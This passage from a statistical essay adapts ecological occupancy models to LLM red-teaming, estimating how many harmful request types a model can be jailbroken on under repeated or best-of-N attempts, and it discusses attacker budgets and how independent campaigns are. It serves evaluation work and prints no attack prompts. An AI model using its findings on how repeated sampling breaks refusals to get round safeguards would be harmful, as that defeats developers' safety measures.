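The theorem still doesn't show that every failure is present. It assumes that the badly behaved component exists, that it stays badly behaved whatever the prompt, and that it remains distinguishable from the rest of the model. A positive probability for one harmful text doesn't establish any of these. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so the experiments used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in. They tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, attitudes that any model trained on web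 text can imitate. A model that never learned how to make a particular toxin might instead respond to the same kind of prompt with confident nonsense.

Even where the assumptions hold, the result only gives a prompt length that is enough to make the model misbehave. Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting prompt length could, at least in theory, act as a guardrail. Whether a model can be made to misbehave then depends on how long a prompt the attacker is allowed to use.

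### Presence above a threshold

A more useful reply to both objections is to replace premise 4 with this one: a site has the failure if a stated kind of attacker, with a stated budget, has at least a stated chance of producing it. For example, a red team might call a request type vulnerable if an attacker has at least a 50% chance of getting a usable answer with 100 prompts, using only published jailbreaks and without access to the model's internal parameters. Under this premise, the random-typing program doesn't have the failure, and neither does any model for which the attacker's chance of success is positive but negligible.

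The description of the attacker matters as much as the number. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks shows what such a description might include. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort and skill it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public technique gets the top score for ease of obtaining, while one that takes months of specialist work to find can get zero. The scale measures how severe a jailbreak is rather than whether one exists, but a red team could use the same factors to specify which attackers' successes count.

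If "published jailbreaks" means whatever is public on the day, closure can fail, because a new blog post can make a request type vulnerable without any change to the model. A jailbreak can also become less severe over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, when the example supposes that no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A definition of presence should therefore fix the attacker's knowledge and tools as of a certain date.

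How low the threshold should be depends on what the developer is deciding. One natural way to set it is by the scale of use. If a request has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer each time, a red team can ignore it in a product that will receive the request a thousand times, but not in one that will receive it a billion times, where the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

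*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each query its own probability of producing the behaviour, instead of classifying the behaviour as present or absent. It uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast how risk grows as more people use the model. This keeps information that a yes-or-no threshold discards, and it seems better for predicting the number of incidents. The method does assume, among other things, that future queries will resemble past ones. A threshold is still helpful when the decision is yes or no, such as whether a request type needs more safety work before release.

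### Living at a site and using it

Ecologists have a similar difficulty with animals that move around. A heron may fish at ten ponds and be at any one of them on a given morning. Suppose it is at a particular pond on a fraction *a* of mornings, chosen at random, and an observer who visits while it is there sees it with probability *d*. The PRESENCE manual allows this random movement as an exception to closure, with ψ as the probability that the heron uses the pond at all. The detection probability is then *p* = *a* × *d*. Repeated morning visits can't separate *a* from *d*, because the observer records no sighting whether the heron was absent or missed.

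Failures in language models are more like a species that visits a site than one that lives there. Each response is a fresh draw, so a harmful response doesn't exist in the model between prompts. The nearest equivalent of a resident species is harmful knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Red teams don't observe that knowledge directly, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that their repeated-sampling results don't establish that it is there. A red team can estimate use, the equivalent of whether a species visits the site. In that estimate, *p* combines the chances that the attacker finds a good prompt, that the model gives a harmful answer to it, and that the judge recognizes the answer as harmful.

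"At all" also needs a time limit. Over a century, a heron would probably land at almost every pond within flying distance, and the share of ponds "used" would approach one. This is the same point as premise 4. An ecologist avoids the problem by asking about use during one season, and a red team's budget sets a similar limit.

### How the estimate changes with the threshold

Suppose a red team knew the true chance that a single response to each of 100 request types is harmful. In this invented example, the chance is 20% for 10 types, 2% for 15 types, 0.1% for 25 types, and one in a billion for the other 50. A type counts as vulnerable if repeated sampling within the budget has at least an even chance of producing a harmful response. The second column gives the minimum chance per response for a type to qualify.

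The last column shows what the basic occupancy model would estimate from two surveys per type, if each survey used the whole budget and the results matched their expected values.

| Budget (responses) | Chance per response needed | Types that qualify | Estimated ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.69% | 25 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 50 | 0.48 |
| 1 billion | 0.00000007% | 100 | 0.95 |

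The language model is the same in every row of the table. The prevalence of vulnerable types goes from 0 to 100% because the definition of "vulnerable" changes. The softmax argument uses the definition in the bottom row.

The estimate of ψ rises too, but it doesn't match the true share exactly. The occupancy model has no setting for the threshold, so the red team can only influence it indirectly, through how much effort goes into each survey. A threshold also breaks the assumption of no false detections. With a budget of 100, the 25 types at 0.1% fall below the threshold. Yet each survey of one of these types still has about a 10% chance of getting a harmful response, so two surveys per type should catch four or five of the 25. These are false detections because the definition classes those types as lacking the failure, even though the judge correctly labeled the responses as harmful.

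The problem is smallest when few request types are near the threshold. If every type had either a high or a negligible chance of failure, several different thresholds would give the same prevalence, and the two-part model would describe the data well. Real request types may not divide so neatly, but a red team can get some idea of whether they do by repeating the analysis with different budgets and checking whether the estimate stabilizes.

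### Three choices of site

So far, we have defined a site as one type of request put to one model version. Other definitions are possible, and the meaning of ψ depends on which one we use.

| Site | What stays fixed | What ψ describes |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Model version and deployment setting | The share of harmful request types that this system is vulnerable to |
| Model version | Type of request and deployment setting | The share of model versions that are vulnerable to this request |
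| Deployment setting | Type of request and model version | The share of products built on this model in which the request works |

A developer who wants to know how much safety work remains would choose request types. The main difficulty is deciding where one type ends and another begins. If the red team splits "making explosives" into 20 types and leaves "fraud" as one, explosives will dominate the estimate. Broader types are also more likely to be vulnerable, just as a county is more likely to contain a toad than a single pond is. "Cybercrime", for example, is more likely to be vulnerable than "writing ransomware for one operating system". Two red teams can therefore correctly test the same model and report different values of ψ because one used broader types.

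Treating each model version as a site would suit a regulator who wants to know how widespread a failure is across the industry, but the number of sites is likely to be small. The MLCommons benchmark tested eight models, fewer than half of the 20 sites in the smallest simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues. Versions from one developer also share training data and methods, so they are unlikely to be independent, and twenty versions from the same family may provide little more information than two or three.

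Deployment settings matter because users rarely interact with a model on its own. A company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), filters and sometimes tools. Anthropic, for instance, reports separate scores for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints. The classifiers around Claude Fable 5 have an adjustable safety margin, and Anthropic set it wider than before, which blocks more borderline requests. A developer who changes such a margin halfway through a red-team exercise breaks closure, even though the model is the same.

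A red team could also treat each combination of request, model version and setting as a site. Ten requests, eight versions and three settings would make 240 sites, but many of them would share a version or a request, so the basic likelihood would overstate how precise the estimate is.

None of these choices fully specifies what the red team is measuring. Kaur argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. The same is true of ψ once presence is defined by a threshold. A claim that a model is vulnerable to 51% of request types is therefore incomplete without stating which attacker it applies to and how many tries that attacker gets.

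### Prevalence and the rate per response

Prevalence also differs from the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what ordinary users experience. In the invented example, about 2.3% of responses would be harmful if each type received the same number of requests, and 86% of those harmful responses would come from the 10 easiest types. A developer who fixed those 10 would cut the share to about 0.3%. But an attacker with 1,000 tries per type would still have at least an even chance of getting a harmful response on 40 types, down from 50. Prevalence is closer to what a determined attacker like this can exploit.

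Published results don't always include enough information to calculate both the rate per prompt and the rate per response. Kaur discusses an early example from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported that in four cases it produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The rate per prompt is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses.

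According to the card, one of the four prompts produced harmful responses in about half of its samples. If that means two or three responses out of five, and each of the other three prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the total is between 5 and 18. The rate per response would then be between 0.3% and 1.1%. The published numbers don't allow a narrower estimate, and they omit the number of harmful responses for each prompt, which an occupancy model would need.

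An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how far apart the two measures can be. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any failures. They then sampled 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models. A check for refusal phrases now counted 100% of the requests as failures of the model, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a Qwen3 model following written criteria counted 50%. An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%. The 100% is the least informative figure, because the refusal check counts even nonsense as a failure if it doesn't contain a refusal.

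If we take the 50% figure at face value, at least 25 of the 5,000 responses were harmful, or 0.5%. The rate per response is unlikely to be above about 6%, because the single-response test would then probably have found a harmful response. The plausible range is therefore roughly twelvefold, even though the share of requests with a failure is known for this judge.

The 50% also doesn't separate requests that have the failure from those that lack it, because it depends on how many times each request was sampled. A request with a 3% chance of success per response has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. For a request with a 0.05% chance, it is about 5%. One hundred samples will therefore usually catch requests with rates above 3% and miss those below 0.05%, with no sharp cutoff in between, and some of the 25 requests that never succeeded might have done so with 1,000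 samples. Nguyen and colleagues say their results don't show that every possible request has a nonzero chance of success. They recommend plotting the share of requests that succeed against the number of samples, which would show how much the prevalence depends on the sampling budget.

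## Unequal detectability and the limit on telling rare from absent

The basic occupancy model gives every vulnerable request type the same detection probability *p*, but real request types probably differ. Recorded variables, such as the attacker's skill, may explain some of the differences. The unexplained remainder, called heterogeneity, makes the estimate of ψ too low. It also creates a more serious problem, because a failure that is present but very hard to trigger leaves almost the same record as one that is absent. Several statistical models can then fit the data about equally well but give different estimates of how many request types have the failure.

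Requests can differ greatly in how easily they get past a defence. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences on the same model. The first stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the second stopped 95.6%. Within 100 attempts per request, the first let through 12 of 100 requests and the second let through 10. The second defence failed about 20 times as often per attempt but let through slightly fewer requests, so its failures must have been concentrated on a few easy requests.

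### Why the estimate of ψ comes out too low

Suppose that 60 of 100 request types are vulnerable. A campaign against a vulnerable type has a 50% chance of breaking it for 30 of these types, and a 10% chance for the other 30. After two campaigns per type, the red team should expect to have broken about 8 types twice, 20 once and 72 never.

The basic model estimates *p* from the success rate of further campaigns against types that one campaign has already broken. Most of those types are easy, so the estimate is too high. The first campaign should break 18 types, 15 easy and 3 hard, and the second should break 7.8 of those 18, or 43%. The true average over all vulnerable types is 30%. Because the model overestimates *p*, it underestimates how many vulnerable types the campaigns missed. Its estimate of ψ is 0.18/0.43, or about 0.42, when the true value is 0.60. The observed share is lower still,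 at 0.28.

With two surveys per site, the size of the error has a simple formula. The model estimates *p* as E[*p*²]/E[*p*], where E means the average over affected sites. Dividing the overall success rate, ψE[*p*], by this gives

estimated ψ = ψ × E[*p*]² / E[*p*²] = ψ / (1 + CV²).

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of *p* divided by its mean. In the example it is 0.2/0.3, so the estimate is 0.60/1.44. CV² can't be negative, so heterogeneity can only lower the estimate.

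The bias has the same direction with more surveys. The probability of at least one detection, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, rises with *p* but levels off. Making half the sites easier and the other half equally harder therefore lowers the average chance of detection, while repeated detections at the easy sites make detection seem more likely than it is. In large samples, if the model's other assumptions hold, its estimate of ψ lies between the observed share and the true value. In a small sample, the estimate can still be too high by chance, and false detections can also raise it.

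In the most extreme case, surveys always detect the failure at some affected sites and never detect it at the others. Any two surveys of a site then agree, so the model's estimate of the detection probability is 1 and it makes no correction.

Ignoring differences in ψ between sites has a less predictable effect. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* shows that the estimated average can be correct, too high or too low, depending on how presence and detection are related. Safety training might link the two by removing a failure from some request types and making it harder to trigger in similar ones. The failure would then be hardest to find in the groups of requests where it is rarest.

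### Counting the routes to a failure

One way to deal with heterogeneity is to model its cause. For animals, an obvious cause is abundance, since a pond with fifty toads is noisier than a pond with one. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, turned this into a model. Suppose that a site has *n* animals and that a survey detects each one with probability *r*, independently of the others. The survey misses all of them with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*, so it detects the species with probability

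*p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If *n* is zero, then *p* is zero. Absence is simply the case of no animals.

Nobody knows *n* for each site, so the model averages over the possible values. A common choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of things scattered at random. If sites have λ animals on average, the probability of *y* detections in *K* surveys is the sum, over *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of

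[e^(−λ) λ^*n* / *n*!] × [*K*! / (*y*!(*K* − *y*)!)] × *p*^*y* × (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *y*),

with *p* calculated from *n* as above. The first bracket is the probability that the site has *n* animals, and the rest is the probability of *y* detections if it does. For sites with no detections, the sum simplifies to

Pr(no detections) = exp(−λ[1 − (1 − *r*)^*K*]).

As the number of surveys grows, the share of sites with no detections falls towards e^(−λ), the share with no animals, so the share of occupied sites is ψ = 1 − e^(−λ). The model has only two parameters, *r* and λ, the same number as the basic occupancy model.

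For a red team, *n* could be the number of independent routes to a failure. A role-play, a translation and a long conversation might each get the same harmful answer from a language model, and a type of request with three working routes is easier to break than a type with one. Royle (2006) points out in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* that *n* need not be a real count and can just be a way to let *p* vary.

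In the earlier example with 100 request types, *r* = 0.19 and λ = 0.84 reproduce both the 62 unbroken types and the 59 successful campaigns. With these values, about 43 types have no route, 36 have one, 15 have two and 5 have three or more. A campaign has a 19% chance of breaking a type with one route and a 34% chance of breaking a type with two. The estimate of ψ rises from 0.51 to 0.57.

That estimate depends on the Poisson assumption, which ties the number of types with no route to the numbers with one, two or three. Nobody has shown that routes to a failure are distributed this way. They may cluster if one weakness in safety training opens several at once. Welsh and colleagues similarly object to linking abundance and occupancy because each can change while the other stays the same. If a developer closed one route in every vulnerable type and left at least one other open, the true ψ wouldn't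 change, but the Poisson model would probably give a lower λ for the new data, and therefore a lower ψ.

### Different distributions can fit the same data

An analyst can also let *p* vary without involving counts, by assuming that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between zero and one, or that there are two classes of site, one easy and one hard. The choice matters because the data can't show which assumption is right.

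Red teams often can't tell a rare vulnerability from an absent one. The problem first became clear in capture-recapture studies, which estimate how many animals have escaped capture. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models could predict essentially identical observations from populations of very different sizes, and that even very large samples would not distinguish them.

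A follow-up, *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004), includes an example that compares a beta distribution with a logit-normal one, which is a bell curve transformed to fit between zero and one. With five trapping occasions, the two models' predicted shares of caught animals seen once, twice and so on up to five times differ by no more than about 0.001. But for every 100 animals caught, the logit-normal model implies that 83 were never caught, and the beta model implies 156.

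Capture data can fail to determine how many animals were missed even when none are nearly impossible to catch. Link compared two distributions of capture probability in which every animal had at least a 5% chance of being caught during the study. The two predict identical data, but one implies 22 uncaught animals per 100 caught and the other implies 15.

Occupancy surveys differ from capture-recapture in one respect that might seem to help. Biologists can't count the animals they never caught, but a red team does know how many request types it never broke. Royle shows that this isn't enough, because those types are a mixture of absent and missed failures. The argument is short. At an affected site, the probability of any detection history is an average of products of *p* and 1 − *p*, and multiplying these out leaves only powers of *p* up to *p*^*K*. The data therefore depend on ψ and the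 distribution of *p* only through the *K* quantities

ψE[*p*], ψE[*p*²], …, ψE[*p*^*K*].

If a second distribution has averages that are all, say, 10% smaller, then a ψ that is 11% larger cancels the difference exactly.

Link gives an example with two distributions of *p*. In the first, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one, so E[*p*^*j*] = 1/(*j* + 1). The second is a complicated polynomial with much more weight near zero, and its E[*p*^*j*] is exactly 14/15 as large for every *j* from one to nine. A red team that runs up to nine campaigns per type would therefore get the same pattern of results if 14/15 of the types were vulnerable and *p* followed the first distribution, or if all of them were vulnerable and *p* followed the second. About 7% of types lack the failure in the first case and none do in the second, but testing more types would never reveal which is true.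 Link anticipates the objection that nobody would think of fitting such a strange distribution, and replies that it could still be the true one.

Ordinary distributions cause nearly as much trouble. Royle took a logit-normal distribution with a typical *p* of about 12% and set the true ψ to 0.75. Royle then found the closest match to it in each of four other families of distributions, assuming five surveys per site.

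| Distribution of *p* | ψ | Sites with 0 detections | 1 | 2 | 3 | Chance of rejecting the model with 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal (true) | 0.75 | 63.0% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 3.7% | 5% |
| Beta | 0.91 | 63.0% | 22.3% | 9.6% | 3.7% | 5% |
| Two classes of site | 0.62 | 63.0% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 3.6% | 5% |
| Poisson counts | 0.57 | 62.9% | 21.3% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 10% |
| Same *p* everywhere | 0.51 | 63.0% | 20.5% | 12.2% | 3.7% | 27% |

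The last column is for a test that rejects a correct model 5% of the time. With 200 sites, the test rejects the beta and two-class models no more often than it rejects the true model, even though one of those two implies that 9% of sites lack the species and the other implies 38%. Even the basic model, which estimates 0.51, would usually pass.

Royle found the same problem in real bird records from 50 roadside stops, each surveyed 11 times in about a month. Observers detected tree swallows at 58% of the stops. Three models fitted these records almost equally well but estimated ψ at 0.67, 0.78 and 0.92. The model with a constant *p* gave 0.59 and fitted far worse. The estimates varied less for catbirds, from 0.43 to 0.47 across the four models that let *p* vary between stops. The blue jay records showed no sign that *p* varied.

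Royle reports that even 10 or 20 surveys per site helped only marginally, because two or more models usually still predicted nearly the same data. Raising detection probabilities worked better. With five surveys, a typical *p* of about 12% and less heterogeneity than in the table, the five models gave ψ values from 0.65 to 0.78. With ten surveys and a typical *p* of 27%, the range was 0.72 to 0.76. The models were still hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one mattered much less. Royle therefore treats low and variable detection as a flaw in survey design that should be fixed before collecting data, and doubts that a more complicated model can correct for it afterwards.

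### The data give a minimum but no maximum

In *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) responded to Link by giving conditions under which the parameters are identifiable within a single family of distributions, such as the beta. These conditions help an analyst who has a reason to trust that family, but they don't help anyone choose between families.

In *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, Mao (2008) shows that data can provide a lower bound on a population's size even when they can't determine the size itself. In *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) prove that one kind of estimate of the uncaught share approaches the best available lower bound.

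The same idea works for red teams. Since E[*p*²] is never smaller than E[*p*]²,

ψ ≥ (overall success rate)² / (probability that two campaigns against the same type both succeed).

In the example with 100 types, the overall success rate is 0.1475. Four campaigns form six pairs for each type, or 600 pairs in all, and both campaigns succeeded in 25 of them, or about 4.2%. The bound is therefore 0.1475²/0.042, or about 0.52. It has sampling error and assumes independent campaigns and no false detections, but it doesn't depend on how *p* varies. The basic occupancy estimate of 0.51 is also best understood as an estimate of the smallest ψ that could explain the data.

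No similar calculation gives an upper bound on ψ below one. If every request type that lacks the failure were replaced with one that breaks once in a billion campaigns, ψ would be one, and no feasible red team would detect the change. Repeated campaigns can therefore provide evidence that at least half of the types are vulnerable, but without an assumption about how *p* varies, they can't show that any type is safe. Defining presence by a threshold, such as at least a 10% chance of success per campaign, avoids this particular problem because the one-in-a-billion types then count as lacking the failure.

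### Refitting the example with no safe types

To see how different the conclusion could be for the 100 request types, suppose that every type is vulnerable and that *p* follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). When α is below one, the density rises steeply as *p* approaches zero, so many types are very hard to break, but none has a *p* of exactly zero. Under this model, the number of successes per type follows a beta-binomial distribution.

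A simple way to fit it is to match the mean and the variance of the number of successes. The mean success rate is 0.1475 per campaign. The variance of the number of successes per type is 0.742, compared with 0.503 if all types had the same *p*. For *K* campaigns and a mean success rate of μ,

variance = *K*μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (*K* − 1)/(α + β + 1)],

which gives α of about 0.78 and β of about 4.53.

| | Data | Basic occupancy | Poisson routes | Beta-binomial, all vulnerable |
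|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never broken | 62 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60.4 |
| Broken once | 21 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 25.1 |
| Broken twice | 13 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Broken three times | 4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Broken four times | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Share of types vulnerable | | 51% | 57% | 100% |
| Chance that an unbroken type is vulnerable | | 21% | 30% | 100% |
| Chance that a fifth campaign breaks an unbroken type | | 6% | 7% | 8% |
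| Expected never broken after 20 campaigns | | 49 | 44 | 26 |

All three models have two parameters and fit well. The data are about three times as probable under the basic occupancy model as under the beta-binomial, which is weak evidence for the occupancy model. The factor was about 1,300 when the alternative assumed that every type was vulnerable and equally hard to break, so almost all of that evidence was against equal difficulty.

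The models' estimates of the probability that an unbroken type is vulnerable range from 21% to 100%, but their estimates of the chance that a fifth campaign would break it range only from 6% to 8%. The models also produce similar estimates of the share of types that are fairly easy to break. The share with more than a 10% chance of breaking per campaign is about 51% in the beta-binomial model, 51% in the basic model and 57% in the Poisson model. Lowering the threshold to 5% raises the beta-binomial figure to 69% and leaves the other two unchanged. The models differ mainly on types that four campaigns had little chance of breaking.

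More campaigns would separate some of these models. After 20 campaigns per type, the basic model predicts that 49 types will remain unbroken and the beta-binomial predicts 26, a gap much larger than the sampling error of about five types. After 100 campaigns per type, the beta-binomial predicts about 8, while the basic model still predicts 49. A leveling off in the number of unbroken types would therefore be evidence against this particular beta-binomial.

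This isn't evidence against every rival explanation. The Poisson model predicts 44 unbroken types after 20 campaigns, and a sample of 100 types is too small to distinguish 44 from 49. A levelling off at 49 would also be consistent with 49 types that each break once in 10,000 campaigns.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Researchers have used the beta assumption on real jailbreak data. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, wanted to predict how many requests an attacker could break with a large number of attempts, using results from a smaller number. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own success probability and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution. The share of requests broken at least once in *N* attempts is then approximately

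1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The unbroken share shrinks as a power of *N*, and α controls the speed. The version of SABER that did best starts from the observed unbroken share after *n* attempts and multiplies it by (*n*/*N*)^α. For example, if 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 30% × 0.1^0.5, or about 9%.

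Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two language models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two automated judges. For each combination, they ran 10,000 attempts per request to get a reliable figure for the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts. They then tried to predict that figure from a random sample of 100 attempts per request. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

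The simpler method assumes that each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never have any. Its predictions were too low in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in the remaining one every request broke. In one case it predicted that 65% of requests would break, and 88% did. This is strong evidence that many requests with no successes in 100 attempts are breakable, at least according to an automated judge.

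The results also show why an average success rate poorly predicts how an attack performs over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but had succeeded on more requests by the fifteenth, because the other attack's successes were concentrated on fewer requests.

SABER's beta distribution implies that every request is breakable, but its accuracy doesn't show that this is true. The simpler method is not an occupancy model, so the comparison doesn't test whether some requests have a success probability of zero. In one combination, about 28% of the requests were still unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The fitted values there, α = 0.15 and β = 0.50, imply that an attacker would need roughly 100 million attempts to break 95% of the requests. At 1,000 attempts, nobody can tell whether the remaining requests would eventually break.

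Feng and colleagues recognize that some requests may be unbreakable, perhaps because of a filter or a fixed refusal. An appendix extends their formula to include a share of such requests, and the share broken then levels off below 100%. Their main predictions use the plain beta distribution, which passed their goodness-of-fit tests in 9 of the 12 combinations. They attribute the three weaker results to borderline *p*-values or to too many requests with success rates near zero or one. Unbreakable requests would produce an excess near zero, but so would very hard ones. The remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, which gives no sign that the plain beta exaggerated how many requests would break.

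The fitted distributions show that the basic occupancy model can underestimate ψ when single attempts are used as surveys. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted distribution had α = 0.54 and β = 16.16, and the fit passed the tests. With two attempts per request, the formula for two surveys gives an expected estimate of ψ of about 0.37, but the attack actually succeeded on 88% of the requests within 1,000 attempts.

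### Whether the correction is worth making

If heterogeneity biases the occupancy estimate by an unknown amount, correcting for missed detections may not be worthwhile. Ecologists have disagreed about this, and the exchange over estimates that reach one was part of that larger dispute. Welsh and colleagues argued that ignoring missed detections can be better than trying to adjust for them.

Their main evidence was a simulation based on their own woodland surveys, with 55 sites and two visits to each. The sites fell into five groups by the age of the surrounding pine plantation. True occupancy was the same in every group, but the detection probability *p* was not. In two groups, *p* followed a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1, which has a mean of 0.33 and many values near zero. In the middle group, it was uniform between zero and one. In the last two, it followed a beta distribution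 with parameters 10 and 2, so it was usually high. The fitted model allowed detection to change with plantation age but not to vary within a group. It usually found, wrongly, that occupancy increased with plantation age.

The formula for two surveys shows where the false trend comes from. The table gives the large-sample result for each kind of group, analysed separately, as a share of the truly occupied sites.

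| Distribution of *p* | Mean *p* | Detected at least once in two visits | Occupancy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 1) | 0.33 | 47% | 56% |
| Evenly spread | 0.50 | 67% | 75% |
| Beta(10, 2) | 0.83 | 96% | 98% |

The correction reduces the error in every row, but most of the error remains in the first two. More visits reduce it only slowly. With five visits, the figures in the first row become 63% and 65%. Welsh and colleagues found that more data even increased the share of simulations with a false upward trend. Additional sites bring the estimates closer together, and if they are centered on the wrong value, fewer will show no trend or a downward one by chance.

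In their reply, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues reran this scenario with 55, 110 or 165 sites and two to five visits, simulating 5,000 datasets for each combination. The occupancy model had a lower mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, than the uncorrected share in all 12 combinations, by 7% to 28%. They also argued that the scenario was extreme, because more than 22% of the occupied sites in the hardest groups had a *p* below 0.05. When they used distributions with the same means but less spread, the occupancy model did clearly better.

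Their results also include a case where the uncorrected share was more accurate than the occupancy model. With 55 sites, two visits, a true occupancy of 0.4, and no unexplained heterogeneity, the mean squared error was 0.017 for the uncorrected share and 0.047 for the occupancy model. The model's correction removed the bias but added more error through random variation. With 165 sites, the two errors were about equal.

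But an analyst can't know this from the uncorrected share alone. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues show that a true occupancy of 0.8 with *p* between 0.14 and 0.27 produces nearly the same uncorrected shares as an occupancy of 0.4 with *p* between 0.42 and 0.64. In both cases, observers would find the species at about 30% of sites after two visits.

In their rejoinder, *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) agreed that ecologists should not simply ignore imperfect detection. They described their simulation as a counterexample to the belief that occupancy models always work, and pointed out that examples of the models working don't refute a counterexample. They mainly argued that ecologists can't tell from the data whether missed detections are the only problem, and so can't tell whether correcting for them helps or harms.

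The reply has the better argument about bias. If unequal detectability is the only violated assumption, the large-sample occupancy estimate for a group of similar sites lies between the uncorrected share and the truth, so the correction can't increase the bias. The correction can still make the estimate worse in small samples, by adding variation, or when another assumption fails, for example because a judge makes false detections.

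Welsh and colleagues are right about what the data can reveal. The size of the remaining error depends on the distribution of *p* near zero, and Royle's results show that even a model that fits well may provide little information about that part of the distribution. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues cite those results and respond that surveys should be designed to have a reasonable chance of detecting the species wherever it occurs.

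The scenario they considered unusual for birds may be normal for language models. In 9 of the 12 combinations that Feng and colleagues tested, the fitted distribution has a larger coefficient of variation than the beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1. Some of that spread could come from requests that the attack can never break, which the beta fit does not model separately. The figures are also for single attempts, and longer campaigns would even out the differences between requests. For the attack on Llama 3.1 8B described above, the expected estimate of ψ would rise from 0.37 with two single attempts per request to about 0.77 with two campaigns of 100 attempts each.

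## Repeat-survey designs and what counts as a repeat

Occupancy models assume that surveys of a site are independent of each other, given the site's true status. Most of the ways a red team can repeat an attempt violate this assumption.

### Which attempts are independent

The easiest way to repeat an attempt is to send the same prompt again. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the average flip rate, a measure of how often repeated responses switch between refusing and complying, was 19.4% at a temperature of 1. It was 7.8% even at temperature zero, where the responses should in principle be identical. Judging each prompt by a single response misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three responses per prompt.

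Extra responses to a prompt help to classify that prompt, but they are a poor way to test a whole type of request, because they all depend on the same wording. Suppose that half of all request types are vulnerable, that 10% of the prompts a red team might write for a vulnerable type can work, and that each response to a working prompt is harmful half the time. The red team writes one prompt per type and samples two responses to it. Then 2.5% of all responses are harmful, but when the first response to a prompt is harmful, the second is also harmful 50% of the time. The basic occupancy model divides 2.5% by 50% and estimates ψ at 0.05, which is the share of types for which the red team's one prompt can work. The true value of ψ is 0.50.

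New prompts from one template have a similar problem. If a red team puts 20 different characters into the same role-play, and the developer has trained the model to refuse that kind of role-play, all 20 prompts will probably fail.

Separate campaigns come closer to independence. Kaur defines an independent replication as rerunning the whole procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. For an automated attacker, a new seed may be enough, but *p* then describes only that attacker, and repeated runs will all miss any failure it cannot find.

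| What the red team repeats | What the attempts share | What they are independent surveys of |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the same prompt | The wording | That prompt |
| Prompt from the same template | The approach | That approach to the request |
| Campaign by the same attacker | The attacker's methods | The request type, for that attacker |
| Campaign by a separate team | Mainly public knowledge | The request type, for teams of that kind |

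Even separate teams can lose their independence. They may exchange prompts that worked, or a provider may flag their shared account and treat its later requests more strictly.

MacKenzie and Royle warn that a study's design can create differences in detectability, for example if the same observer always visits the same sites. If a red team's best attackers spend all their time on fraud and its beginners on cybercrime, the model will seem harder to break on cybercrime requests. MacKenzie and Royle recommend rotating observers among the sites and changing the order of visits each day. A red team can do the same with attackers and request types.

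### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one survey

A skilled red teamer usually bases each prompt on the model's earlier replies. If the model refuses a direct request but answers a question about history, the next prompt may build on that answer. A hundred prompts written this way are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, and considers counting the prompts separately the most likely way for an evaluator to overstate the evidence for safety.

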